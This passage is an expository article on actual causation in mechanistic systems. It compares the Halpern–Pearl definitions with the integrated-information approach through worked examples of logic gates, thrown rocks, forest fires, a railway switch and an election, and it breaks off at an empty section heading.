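# Actual causation in mechanistic systems: how to decide which events caused which

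## The question of what caused what

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome that it brought about. For example, "faulty brakes caused yesterday's accident" is a claim of actual causation. Philosophers also call it token or singular causation, and they have argued over how to define it since the eighteenth century because blame, legal liability and explanation depend on it. Computer scientists and neuroscientists have since taken up the problem for logic circuits, neural networks and simulated agents. An engineer can know every mechanism in such a system, so disputes about what caused its behaviour don't always come from missing facts.

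*What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of AlphaGo, the neural network that repeatedly beat human champions at Go. Its engineers can record every parameter of the network and every state it passes through on the way to a move. But they can't tell from the recording alone which part of the board position caused the move, because it contains everything that happened, relevant or not. Physics is little help, since physicists can describe how a system evolves with equations that contain no notion of cause.

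The difficulty appears even in a single logic gate with two inputs, A and B, and one output, C, each of which is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). In the recorded events, A and B were both on, and C then came on. An AND gate, which needs both inputs on, would produce this record. So would an OR gate, which needs only one, and an equality gate, which comes on whenever its inputs match. Albantakis and colleagues analyze several gates with this same record and find that the causes and effects differ from gate to gate.

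So an investigator has to know the mechanism as well as the states, but even both together are not enough. AlphaGo's parameters are its mechanism, and having them did not settle what caused what. Likewise, a person who knows that the gate is an OR gate still has to decide whether A, B, both or neither caused C to come on. The philosopher Hitchcock (2021) argues in *Pearl on Actual Causation* that a model of how a system works is enough to predict what would happen under any change to it, but that picking out the actual causes also requires a definition of actual causation.

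### Actual and general causation

General causation, or type causation, concerns which kinds of events tend to produce which others. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives "smoking causes lung cancer" as an example. The corresponding claim of actual causation is that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year. The general claim would still be true even if something else caused David's cancer.

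The same contrast applies to AlphaGo. A Go player might ask whether AlphaGo typically invades when its opponent builds a *moyo*, a loose framework for claiming territory. One could answer this general question by looking at many games. What caused a particular invasion is a question of actual causation, and other games would help answer it only by revealing how the network works.

Claims of actual causation therefore depend on how events played out, and people usually make them afterward. In Hitchcock's example, a girl named Suzy throws a stone at a window. Beforehand, nobody may be able to tell whether she will throw it or whether it will go where she wants, but once the window has broken, it is easy to judge that her throw broke it.

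In *Causes and Explanations* (2008, first published in a journal in 2005), Halpern and Pearl use generic causal knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start forest fires, to work out whether arson caused one particular fire. This exposes them to a charge of circularity, because they explain causation with models that already contain causal relationships. They reply that their aim is to get from generic causal knowledge to the causes of single events, which is hard enough to need its own theory, and that they never meant to reduce causation to something non-causal.

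### A gate as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation or probability rule that specifies how its value depends on the others. The gate has the variables A, B and C. Philosophers disagree about whether causes are events or facts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, but people who work with causal models usually take them to be values of variables, so a candidate cause is something like A = 1.

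If the gate is an AND gate, its output is C = A ∧ B, where ∧ means "and". For an OR gate, it is C = A ∨ B. These are structural equations and, unlike the equations of school algebra, they have a direction. Halpern and Pearl compare the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left. Switching an input can change the output, but forcing the output wire to 0 does not change the inputs.

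Suppose that a single switch outside the gate, U, sets both A and B, so that A = U and B = U. U is called an exogenous variable, meaning that factors outside the model determine its value, and A, B and C are called endogenous. The context is the set of values that the exogenous variables take on a particular occasion. Here the context is U = 1, so the equations give A = 1, B = 1 and, for either an AND or an OR gate, C = 1.

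An intervention sets a variable from outside the system, overriding the rule that normally determines its value. Setting A to 0, written A ← 0, replaces the equation A = U with A = 0 and leaves every other equation unchanged. Variables downstream of A may change, but those upstream do not, so U stays at 1.

Intervening to set A to 0 is quite different from observing that A is 0. Suppose the gate is an OR gate and one switch controls both A and B. Whenever A is off in the observed runs, C is off too, because the switch has also turned off B. But if someone leaves the switch on and intervenes to set A to 0, B stays on, and so C does too. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this framework, marks the difference with the "do-operator". In the observed runs, the probability that C = 0 given that A = 0 is 1, while the probability that C = 0 given do(A = 0), with the switch on, is 0.

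### The but-for test

The simplest way to get from a causal model to an actual cause comes from the common law. An event counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In terms of the model, X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y when two conditions hold:

1. X = x and Y = y are the actual values.
2. There is some other value x′ such that, after the intervention X ← x′, Y no longer equals y.

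The table gives the output C of each gate in the context where both inputs start on.

| Intervention | AND gate | OR gate | Equality gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A ← 0 and B ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The test seems to give the right answer for the AND gate. Turning off either input turns off the output, so A = 1 and B = 1 are both but-for causes. In Halpern's version, a forest burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match, so there would have been no fire if either had been missing.

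The but-for test breaks down for an OR gate when both inputs are on. Turning off either input leaves the output on, because the other is enough to keep it on, so neither is a but-for cause. Similarly, if lightning and an arsonist's match both occurred, and either alone could have burned the forest, then by this test neither caused the fire. That is hard to accept, since the fire plainly had something to do with them.

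One can also change both inputs together. Andreas and Guenther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, do this for two neurons, either of which can make a third fire. If both are silent, the third is silent too, so the pair passes a but-for test that each neuron fails individually. This doesn't settle whether each neuron is itself a cause, and opinions differ. Hitchcock reports that when two stones hit a window at the same moment, most people judge both throws to be causes, though he allows that they may instead be parts of one joint cause. The philosopher David Lewis thought that such cases make poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgement about them.

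### Overdetermination and preemption

The OR gate is an example of overdetermination, in which more than enough causes for the outcome were present and active. If one of them were removed, the others would still produce the outcome.

In preemption, one cause produces the outcome and thereby stops a backup from doing so. Without that cause, the backup would have produced the outcome instead.

A small change to the circuit produces the other case. The OR gate stays, but B is now controlled by an inverter connected to A instead of by the switch, so B = ¬A (B is on exactly when A is off). With A on, B is off and C is on. Setting A to 0 turns B on, and C stays on. The but-for test therefore fails to count A = 1 as a cause, although A was the only input that was on. This failure is worse than the one with overdetermination, because hardly anyone doubts that A = 1 is a cause here. Hitchcock traces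 recognition of the problem back at least to a 1925 law review article on proximate cause.

In the inverter circuit, the backup never starts. Lewis called such cases early preemption. In late preemption, the backup is already under way when the outcome occurs. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. In a legal version, two fires advance on a house, and one burns it down before the other arrives. Most people would call the fire that arrived first the cause of the damage, even though the house would have burned down either way.

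Late preemption also shows that a model can have too few variables to identify the cause. If the only variables are Suzy's throw, Billy's throw and the shattering, and either throw shatters the bottle, the model is the OR gate again. Suzy's and Billy's throws have identical roles in it, so no definition could identify Suzy's throw as the cause from that model alone. Halpern and Pearl add variables for whose rock hits the bottle.

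### From Lewis to the present methods

David Hume defined cause counterfactually in 1748, writing that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed", but he did not develop the idea. Lewis turned it into a serious theory in 1973, after philosophers had worked out how to assess counterfactual statements by comparing possible worlds. Lewis thought of a cause as something that makes a difference. To deal with preemption, he held that *c* causes *e* if a chain of events leads from *c* to *e* and each event in the chain depends on the one before it.

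The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates this with two assassins. One fires at a dictator, and the other, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. The death does not depend on her taking aim, since her partner would have fired if she had not. But the bullet in mid-flight depends on her taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then her partner has given up. This chain of dependence makes her a cause of the death.

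Lewis's definition does not work for Suzy. When her rock is in mid-flight, Billy's is on its way too, so the shattering does not depend on her rock and the chain of dependence has a gap. The definition can also count too many events as causes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and because he ducked he walks on unhurt. Each step depends on the last, so by Lewis's definition the boulder caused him to walk on. Most people find this absurd. Lewis accepted it, and argued that people who resist are confusing what boulders generally do with what this one did.

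Pearl put the problem in terms of structural equations, which social scientists had long used and which seem to go back to Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s. He defined actual cause in the last chapter of his book *Causality* (2000) and published another definition with Joseph Halpern in 2001. The central idea of the 2001 definition is to run the but-for test under a contingency, meaning with other variables held at chosen values. In the OR gate, the output depends on A when B is held at 0. Without restrictions, this test would count far too many events as causes. Billy's throw, for example, would be a cause of the shattering, because the shattering depends on it when Suzy is held back. Most of the later work has been about which contingencies to allow. Halpern and Pearl tightened the conditions in 2005 after a counterexample from Mark Hopkins and Pearl, and in 2015 Halpern proposed the modified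 HP definition, which holds other variables only at their actual values.

Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues built the other method from integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness. *What Caused What?* (2019), the journal version of their 2017 paper, replaces the single contingency with an average over all the states that the other variables could have taken. The result is a causal account, which lists all actual causes and effects in one step of a system, with a strength for each.

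### What the two methods are for

Halpern and Pearl want a definition that agrees with sensible causal judgements, and they think the best way to assess one is by its intuitive appeal and how well it handles examples. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the "right" one, and that the most he can hope to show is that it is useful. He therefore uses the puzzle cases as evidence. If a definition gives a bad answer about Billy's throw, that counts against it, roughly as a failed prediction counts against a theory.

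Albantakis and colleagues distrust this procedure, in which someone proposes a definition that fits the known examples, someone else finds a new example that it doesn't fit, and the definition is changed to fit. People still can't be confident that the definition works beyond the tested examples, which are mostly simple stories with on-off variables. Albantakis and colleagues also point out that people's judgements vary with what is normal or morally acceptable, so two stories with the same causal model can draw contradictory answers. People may also have no intuitions about which neurons in a large network produced a misclassification.

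Their own goal is a complete, quantitative account of a fully specified mechanism. They set aside how to choose the model, and they need the probability of every transition, including those from states the system may rarely enter. They think taking a mechanism seriously requires this. The table above partly supports them. Changing one input at a time gives the same results for the AND gate and the equality gate, which differ only when both inputs are off.

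The complaint about patching definitions seems fair, particularly for neural networks. But a method that isn't justified by people's judgements needs another justification, and this one relies on five principles from integrated information theory. Under one of them, exclusion, an occurrence (one or more elements in their actual states) has at most one actual cause, which may span several elements. Applying that rule consistently won't persuade a reader who sees no reason to accept it. Albantakis and colleagues still mention intuition in their method's favour when the two agree.

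Hitchcock doubts that any definition will capture everyone's judgements. He suspects that actual causation may be partly subjective, like justice, but that it rests on an objective causal structure. If he is right, two people could agree on every entry in the table and still reasonably disagree about what caused the OR gate to come on.

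## Building the causal model

Both methods require the analyst to build a causal model first. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue that no set of variables is uniquely correct, but that once people have chosen the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe interventions on them. After a car crash, for example, a traffic engineer may blame the design of the road, a sociologist the pub where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. They can give different answers without disagreeing about any equation, because each has different variables in mind.

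For a circuit, a neural network or a simulated agent, the analyst chooses the variables and their possible values, fixes the background conditions, sets the time step, and then finds the rule each element follows.

### Variables and their values

In a mechanistic system, the obvious variables are the elements, such as gates or neurons, and their values are their possible states. An event that no variable represents cannot count as a cause. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock compare the variables to the language of a discussion in which nobody can create new events once it has begun.

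A variable also needs enough values. Suppose a homeowner's front door is stuck. A normal push leaves it shut, and a solid push opens it. If only the door matters, a variable with two values (solid push or not) is enough. But suppose the homeowner also forgot to turn off an alarm that any push will trigger. "Not a solid push" now covers both a normal push, which sets off the alarm, and no push, which doesn't. The variable needs a third value before an equation for the alarm can be correct.

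Different variables must not be logically related. Halpern and Hitchcock give an example that breaks this rule, a model with one variable for whether Martha says "hello" and another for whether she says it loudly. Nobody can intervene to make her say it loudly without saying it. The values of a single variable must exclude one another. A variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle and 0 if Billy's does is a mistake because both rocks could hit, or neither.

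### Background conditions and the time step

A background condition is a factor that the analyst holds at its actual value and does not consider as a possible cause. In the forest fire, Halpern and Hitchcock take it as given that there was enough oxygen and the wood was dry. For a circuit, the background might include the power supply and any inputs from outside the part under study. The legal scholars Hart and Honoré observed that it makes sense to say oxygen caused a fire only if its presence was abnormal. In that case, the analyst should make oxygen a variable. Moving a factor into or out of the background can also change how strong the remaining causes are.

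Albantakis and colleagues require that each element's state depend only on the state of the system one step earlier, so the time step has to match how long elements take to affect one another. If the step is too long, one element can change and affect another before the step is over. If it is too short, some influences take several steps to arrive, and the previous state no longer contains everything that determines the next one. When all the gates in a circuit update together, the natural time step is the interval between updates.

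### Finding each element's rule

The first example that Albantakis and colleagues analyze is a system of two gates, an OR gate and an AND gate. Each gate receives the last output of both gates, including its own. Someone who has the design can read the rules from it:

OR(t) = OR(t−1) ∨ AND(t−1)

AND(t) = OR(t−1) ∧ AND(t−1)

Someone without the design can put the system into every possible state, with the background conditions fixed, and record what follows.

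| State set at t−1 (OR, AND) | State at t (OR, AND) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Watching the system run would not be enough to build its causal model. Left alone in (0, 0), (1, 0) or (1, 1), the system stays there forever, and no state leads to (0, 1). An observer who had seen only the first three states could conclude that each gate copies its own last output. That would fit every observation, but it would mean that the AND gate could never affect the OR gate. An experimenter can tell the difference only by setting the system to (0, 1), since two copying gates would stay there and the real ones move to (1, 0).

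If the elements are noisy, the experimenter has to set each state many times and record how often each result follows. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of elements, and thirty on-off elements have more than a billion joint states. If the wiring is known, testing the elements one at a time takes far fewer tests. An element with three inputs has only eight input states, so thirty such elements would need 240 tests.

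### Unrolling feedback

The Halpern–Pearl definitions are normally applied to acyclic models, in which no chain of influence leads from a variable back to itself. The equations of such a model have exactly one solution in each context. A model of the two gates is cyclic, because each gate influences itself and the other.

The remedy is to give each element a separate variable for each time step. The OR gate becomes OR(t−1) and OR(t), and the AND gate becomes AND(t−1) and AND(t). Four arrows lead from the earlier pair to the later pair, and none leads back. The analyst needs eleven variables per gate to follow the system through ten updates. Albantakis and colleagues call the result a dynamical causal network.

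Halpern and Hitchcock show what goes wrong without the copies. A careless camper plans a trip for June and will go unless there is a forest fire in May. If he goes, he will leave a campfire unattended and start a forest fire. Suppose C is 1 if he goes and F is 1 if there is a fire at any time. Then C = 1 − F and F = C, which no values satisfy. Giving F three values, for no fire, a fire in May and a fire in June, makes the equations solvable but still wrong, because they imply that starting a fire in June would make the camper go on his trip. The model works with separate variables for a fire in May (F₁) and a fire in June (F₂), where C = 1 − F₁ and F₂ = C × (1 − F₁).

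### What the network assumes

Albantakis and colleagues assume that no element influences another within a time step. The direction of causation then follows from the order of events, because only earlier states can affect later ones.

They also assume that there are no hidden common causes. Any outside factor that affects the elements must be among the background conditions. Otherwise two elements might change together because of something missing from the model, and the analyst could mistake the correlation for one element influencing the other.

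Finally, the elements must be independent of one another given the previous state. If v(t) is the state of the whole system at time t and vᵢ(t) is the state of element i, then

p(v(t) | v(t−1)) = ∏ᵢ p(vᵢ(t) | v(t−1))

where ∏ᵢ means the product over all elements. Deterministic systems satisfy this automatically. A noisy system may not. Suppose that two elements each come on half the time after a certain state, but always together because they share a source of noise. The formula gives a probability of ¼ that both come on, when the true figure is ½. An experimenter can find such failures by comparing the joint frequencies with the product, and can often repair them by adding the shared source to the model as another element.

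### The railway switch

Even among models that meet all the requirements so far, modelling choices can change the verdict. In one well-known puzzle, an engineer flips a switch, so an approaching train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives just as it would have otherwise. Halpern compares three models of whether the flip caused the arrival. All three have a variable F, which is 1 if the engineer flips the switch, and a variable A, which is 1 if the train arrives.

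In the simplest model, the only other variable is T, the track that the train takes. The train arrives whatever the values of F and T, so the flip is not a cause of its arrival. But for the same reason, nothing else in this model could count as a cause.

Another model replaces T with LB and RB, which are 1 if the left and right tracks, respectively, are blocked. Both tracks were in fact clear. The 2001 and 2005 definitions let the analyst suppose that the left track was blocked, in which case the train arrives only if the engineer flips the switch. They therefore count the flip as a cause. The modified HP definition does not, because it allows LB to be held only at its actual value of 0.

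The philosopher Ned Hall instead used two variables, LT and RT, for whether the train went down the left track and whether it went down the right track. The train did not go down the left track, so LT was 0. If the analyst holds LT at 0 and sets F to 0, the train goes down neither track and does not arrive, so all three definitions count the flip as a cause.

| Variables besides F and A | 2001 and 2005 definitions | Modified HP definition |
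|---|---|---|
| T | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| LB and RB | Cause | Not a cause |
| LT and RT | Cause | Cause |

Halpern and Hitchcock object that LT and RT are not independent, since a train can't be on both tracks at once. They prefer LB and RB, which can represent every relevant possibility. Their objection seems right, and the verdict from Hall's variables also depends on a case in which the train has left one track without entering the other. But the definitions disagree about LB and RB, so choosing better variables does not settle the matter.

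Halpern and Hitchcock tried to keep the flip from counting as a cause by excluding contingencies less normal than what actually happened, such as a blocked track. But suppose both tracks are actually blocked. The 2001 and 2005 definitions then count the flip as a cause of the train's failure to arrive, because the train would have arrived if the left track had been clear and she had not flipped the switch. Their rule does not exclude this contingency, since a clear track is more normal than a blocked one. The modified definition gives the sensible answer in both cases, that the flip is not a cause.

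### The forest fire with added variables

The modified definition at least avoids one questionable verdict in the railway example. It is more sensitive to the choice of variables in the forest fire example. In the version where either the lightning (L) or the arsonist's match (MD) is enough to start the fire, the equation for the fire is FF = L ∨ MD, and both happened. Under the modified definition, neither is a cause by itself, but the two together are a cause, and each is part of it.

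Halpern then adds three variables for the mechanism by which the forest burned:

- A = L ∧ ¬MD (lightning alone)
- B = ¬L ∧ MD (the match alone)
- C = L ∧ MD (both)

The equation for the fire becomes FF = A ∨ B ∨ C, and the forest burns in the same circumstances as before. In the actual case, A and B were 0 and C was 1. If the analyst holds A and B at 0 and removes the lightning, C becomes 0 and there is no fire. The lightning is therefore now a cause by itself, and so is the match, by the same argument.

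Suppose instead that the analyst adds only B and writes FF = L ∨ B. With B held at 0, removing the lightning prevents the fire, so the lightning is a cause. Removing the match changes nothing, because the lightning still starts the fire, so the match is no longer even part of a cause. By symmetry, an analyst who added only A would find that the match is a cause and the lightning is not. A defence lawyer and a prosecutor could therefore agree on everything that happened and on when forests burn, yet each build a model that supports their own side.

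### The dispute over added variables

Albantakis and colleagues accept adding variables when the original model leaves out something relevant, such as the fact that Suzy's rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not. They object to adding variables just because a definition gives a bad answer. They say the extra variables in one of Halpern's voting examples arguably only build the desired result into the model.

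Albantakis and colleagues make a related complaint using the example of a lamp with three switches, each with three positions. The lamp comes on if at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1, while B and C are both at −1. The 2001 and 2005 definitions count A's position as a cause, although it matches neither of the others. Halpern had earlier responded that the same equation fits another story, in which the lamp comes on if some position has no switch in it. In that story A's position matters because it helps to leave position 0 empty. He distinguished the two stories by adding variables for the mechanism. Albantakis and colleagues reply that the richer model is interesting but describes "a different physical system". If the lamp takes its inputs directly from the switches, no story about intermediate steps can change what caused it to come on.

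Halpern argues that added variables record what the modeller cares about. Including A, B and C in the forest-fire model suggests that the modeller wants to know how the fire started. Without the lightning there would still have been a fire, but by a different mechanism. He also suggests that the variables might represent the fire's intensity, which could be greater with both causes. If the modeller adds only B, he thinks only the lightning should count as a cause, because the modeller then cares about the mechanism only as far as it involves lightning. This fits Halpern and Pearl's earlier view that the choice of model is ultimately subjective and depends partly on its use.

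For circuits, Albantakis and colleagues have the stronger argument. B would be an extra gate that takes a time step to respond, so the lightning signal would need a relay to reach the final gate at the same time as B's output. An engineer can open the device and check whether the gate and relay exist. If they don't, a model that includes them describes a different device. Their argument is weaker where nobody has settled what the system's elements are. They leave that question aside, so their view that a physical system's causal model "is what it is" applies only after someone has answered it.

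Halpern is right that people sometimes care about the mechanism, but they could represent that interest in the outcome variable instead. If the question is why the fire was so intense, the analyst can give FF a separate value for an intense fire. Both the lightning and the match then pass the ordinary but-for test, and the change of question is explicit in the model. Halpern acknowledges a practical limit on adding variables. When Beer and colleagues look for the causes of software errors, the program's specification determines the variables, and an automated analysis has no principled way to add more.

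### Testing whether a verdict is stable

Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, asks how unstable a causal verdict can be as a model grows. He considers only conservative extensions, which add variables without changing any relation among the old ones. Even so, he proves that under the 2005 definition the verdict can alternate between "cause" and "not a cause" forever.

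His proof starts with two unrelated events, A = 1 and B = 1. He adds a variable X, which is actually 1, and makes B equal 0 only if A and X are both 0. While X is 1, A still has no effect on B. But the 2005 definition lets the analyst hold X at 0, where B depends on A, so A = 1 becomes a cause of B = 1. Adding another variable can cancel the effect of X, adding a further one can restore it, and so on. The modified definition does not allow X to be held at 0, so under it A = 1 is only part of a joint cause with X = 1. The forest fire example shows that the modified definition is not stable either.

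Halpern finds the result disconcerting but doubts that it matters much in practice, because most features that people have failed to notice are irrelevant except in very abnormal circumstances. He proves that a single event that is not a cause can't become one in a conservative extension if states in which a new variable departs from its equation are less normal than what happened, and the analyst ignores those states. A cause can still become a non-cause, but it can't change back. He admits that this assumption about normality is strong. It would also rule out some useful reasoning. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, for example, the modified definition relies on a case in which she doesn't throw and Billy's accurate rock somehow misses.

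An analyst can still test a verdict by listing the components that a critic could reasonably want in the model, adding them one at a time, and checking that the old variables still behave as before in every state. Halpern and Hitchcock think that if the verdict eventually stops changing, that is a strong reason to accept the model reached at that point. If the verdict keeps alternating, a lawyer could fairly object to any model in the series.

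They also suggest looking for new paths of influence. Adding a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire only lengthens an existing path and should not affect the verdict. Adding B creates a new path, because the lightning now affects the forest fire both directly and through B. They had not proved this intuition, so a new path is a reason to recompute the verdict, not proof that it is wrong.

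A verdict may also depend on one particular state. If the flip is a cause only because of a state in which the train is on neither track, the analyst should ask whether anyone could put the real system into that state. If two defensible models still give different verdicts, the analyst should report both, along with the variable that accounts for the difference.

### Causality without structural equations

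Sometimes no choice of variables gives a suitable structural model. The candidate cause might be a disjunction, such as "A or B was on", or the claim might concern what an agent believed. The analyst might also ask a backtracking question, such as how the inputs would have differed if a neuron had been silent. The analyst can't answer this with an ordinary intervention, because it leaves everything upstream of the neuron unchanged.

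Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, extend the modified HP definition to any model in which counterfactual statements are true or false. On their definition, A is a cause of B when three conditions hold:

1. A and B are both true.
2. There is some true statement C such that, if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false.
3. No weaker statement than A would do in its place.

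C plays the same role as the variables held at their actual values in a structural model. We can interpret the counterfactual in the second condition using Lewis's theory, where it is true if B is false in all the closest possible states where A is false and C is true. If C can only be a conjunction of statements about the values of variables, the definition agrees exactly with the modified HP definition in structural models.

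Lewis's closest states may also differ upstream, so the definition can allow backtracking. To prevent backtracking, the analyst includes the actual context in C.

The analyst must still decide which statements can serve as C. Allowing every disjunction would make the definition useless, because any true statement would then meet the second condition for any other true statement. When A and B are both true, "A or not B" is also true. If A had been false and that disjunction had still been true, B would have been false.

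More moderate choices also affect the verdict. Halpern and Pass imagine that Bob is in a room with a bomb that only a secret 100-digit code can defuse. He runs away, and the bomb explodes. The HP definition counts his running away as a cause, because he could have stayed and entered the right code. If C can't contain disjunctions, the new definition depends on what he would have entered if he had stayed, so running away is a cause if and only if he knew the code. Halpern and Pass find this verdict more reasonable, but think the HP verdict is arguably better if the code has only one digit.

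This flexibility is a drawback in studying a physical system, because an experimenter can measure what a circuit does after each intervention but can't determine by experiment which possible states are closest to the actual one. A structural model is usually the better choice if one is available.

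## Testing a candidate cause with the Halpern–Pearl definitions

Given a causal model and a context, an analyst can test any event, or any set of events, as a cause. Let X stand for one or more variables with actual values x, and let φ be the outcome. In every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, X = x is an actual cause of φ when it meets three conditions:

1. Occurrence: X = x and φ both happened.
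2. Dependence: φ depends on X = x under an allowed contingency.
3. Minimality: no smaller part of X = x meets the dependence condition.

Halpern explains minimality with the example of someone who drops a lit cigarette and sneezes. If dropping the cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing would together pass the dependence condition too, but the minimality condition keeps the sneeze from counting as part of the cause.

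The versions differ only in the dependence condition. Under all of them, an event is a cause if changing it alone would have prevented the outcome (a but-for cause), because the analyst doesn't need to hold anything else fixed.

### Three versions of the dependence condition

Below, [X ← x′] φ means that φ happens after the intervention X ← x′, ¬φ means that φ does not happen, and an asterisk marks an actual value.

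In the original version of 2001, the analyst splits the endogenous variables into two groups. W contains the variables that the analyst will set by hand, and Z contains the rest, including X. The condition holds if there are alternative values x′ for X and some values w for W such that:

- Necessity: [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ
- Sufficiency: [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z

The analyst may set the variables in W to any values, including values they never had, provided that changing X then prevents the outcome. The sufficiency clause limits this freedom by requiring that, with X at its actual value, the outcome still occurs after the changes to W, even when the analyst also resets any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

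The updated version of 2005 keeps the necessity clause and strengthens the other one:

- Sufficiency: [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z

The outcome must now also occur when the analyst makes only some of the changes to W and lets the other variables in W follow their equations.

The modified version of 2015 needs a single clause:

- [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ, for some set W and some values x′

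The analyst may freeze other variables, but only at their actual values. The definition has no sufficiency clause because φ still occurs when X and W are set to the values they already had.

In Halpern's terminology, a witness is a choice of W, its values and x′ that meets the dependence condition. One witness is enough to show that an event meets the condition, but to show that an event fails it, the analyst must rule out every possible choice, which takes a lot of work in large systems.

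### Suzy's rock and Billy's rock

If the only variables are Suzy's throw (ST), Billy's throw (BT) and the shattering of the bottle (BS), the modified version treats the two throws as one joint cause. To tell them apart, Halpern and Pearl add SH and BH, which are 1 if Suzy's or Billy's rock, respectively, hits the intact bottle:

SH = ST

BH = BT ∧ ¬SH

BS = SH ∨ BH

Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. In fact both threw, so ST, BT, SH and BS are 1 and BH is 0.

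| Intervention | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ST ← 0, with BH held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BT ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BT ← 0, with BH held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To test Suzy's throw under the modified version, the analyst first checks that she threw and that the bottle shattered. If the analyst sets ST to 0 and holds nothing else fixed, the bottle still shatters because Billy's rock hits it. In the actual case, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so the analyst may hold BH at 0. With BH held at 0, setting ST to 0 leaves the bottle intact, so the dependence condition holds. The minimality condition also holds because Suzy's throw is a single event.

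Holding BH at 0 works because it keeps the backup in its actual state. A model with only the two throws has no variable for whether Billy's rock hits, so the analyst can't hold that fact fixed. The analyst could hold Billy's throw at 1, but then the bottle would shatter regardless of the other throw.

Freezing variables at their actual values doesn't make the shattering depend on Billy's throw. When BT is 0, Suzy's rock still hits. Freezing ST or SH at 1 guarantees the shattering, and freezing BH at 0 makes no difference. Billy's throw can't be part of a joint cause with Suzy's either, because hers passes the test alone, so the pair isn't minimal.

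The two earlier versions give the same verdicts but test for causation differently. For Suzy's throw, the analyst can suppose that Billy doesn't throw, in which case the bottle shatters only if Suzy throws. Testing Billy's throw the same way, with ST set to 0, satisfies the necessity clause but not the sufficiency clause. That clause requires the bottle to shatter even when BH returns to its actual value of 0, but the bottle doesn't shatter then because neither rock hits it.

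According to Halpern, the equations need not assume from the start that Suzy's rock arrives first. The context can determine who hits first, or the modeller can use a separate variable for each moment, and the analysis stays essentially the same.

### The loaded gun

The original version ran into trouble with an example from Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies (D = 1) if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C fires one that he loaded himself:

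D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C

In the actual case, A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does, so A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. As a circuit, this is an AND gate feeding an OR gate, with the AND gate off. Clearly, C's shot is a cause and A's loading isn't, since nobody fired the gun A loaded.

Under the original version, however, the analyst can set B to 1 and C to 0. In that contingency, the prisoner dies if A loads the gun and lives if A does not, so the necessity clause holds. The sufficiency clause also holds, because no variable remaining in Z could change the result. The original version therefore counts A's loading the gun as a cause.

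The updated version blocks this by requiring that the outcome still occur when the analyst makes only half of the change. If the analyst sets C to 0 and leaves B alone, A loads the gun, nobody shoots, and the prisoner lives, so this witness fails.

The modified version never reaches that step, because it doesn't allow the analyst to set B to 1 or C to 0. While C stays at 1, the prisoner dies whatever A does. C's shot is an ordinary but-for cause of the death.

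### Parts of causes

When both inputs of an OR gate are on, the modified version gives one joint cause, A = 1 ∧ B = 1. Halpern calls each event in such a conjunction part of a cause, and thinks what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. The modified version has the advantage of distinguishing the OR gate from the AND gate, where each input is a cause by itself. Under the two earlier versions, each input is a cause in both gates.

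Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, reports that Halpern later suggested treating "part of a cause" as a synonym for "cause". This is closer to how people talk, but it loses the distinction between the two gates. It also brings back a verdict that the modified version seemed to avoid, that flipping the switch is a cause of the train's arrival. In the railway model with a variable for whether each track is blocked, the flip is not a cause by itself, but the flip and the clear left track are a joint cause. The train would not have arrived if the engineer had left the switch alone and the left track had been blocked, and neither change alone would have stopped it. An analyst who uses the modified version should therefore say whether an event is a cause or only part of one.

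Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause by itself under both earlier versions. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are a joint cause under the modified version, so the outcome does not happen when both change. To show that X₁ is a cause under the original version, the analyst uses the contingency in which X₂ has already changed. In that contingency, the outcome does not happen if X₁ also changes, but it does happen if X₁ keeps its actual value. If it did not, changing X₂ while holding X₁ fixed would be enough to prevent the outcome, and the pair would not be minimal. The same reasoning covers larger joint causes and the remaining sufficiency checks.

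The reverse does not hold, as an example from Jonathan Livengood shows. A candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. Under the two earlier versions, each of the 17 votes is a cause of the victory and the other 2 are not. But if there is also a third candidate, who gets no votes, the 2 votes for the loser become causes of the victory. If 8 of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, the result would have been 9, 2 and 8. If one of the loser's supporters had then done the same, there would have been a tie at 9, so in this contingency the victory depends on that person having voted for the loser. The modified version rules out this contingency. Under it, any 8 of the 17 votes for the winner form a joint cause, because moving them to the loser reverses the result, and the 2 votes for the loser are not part of any cause.

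### The bodyguard's antidote

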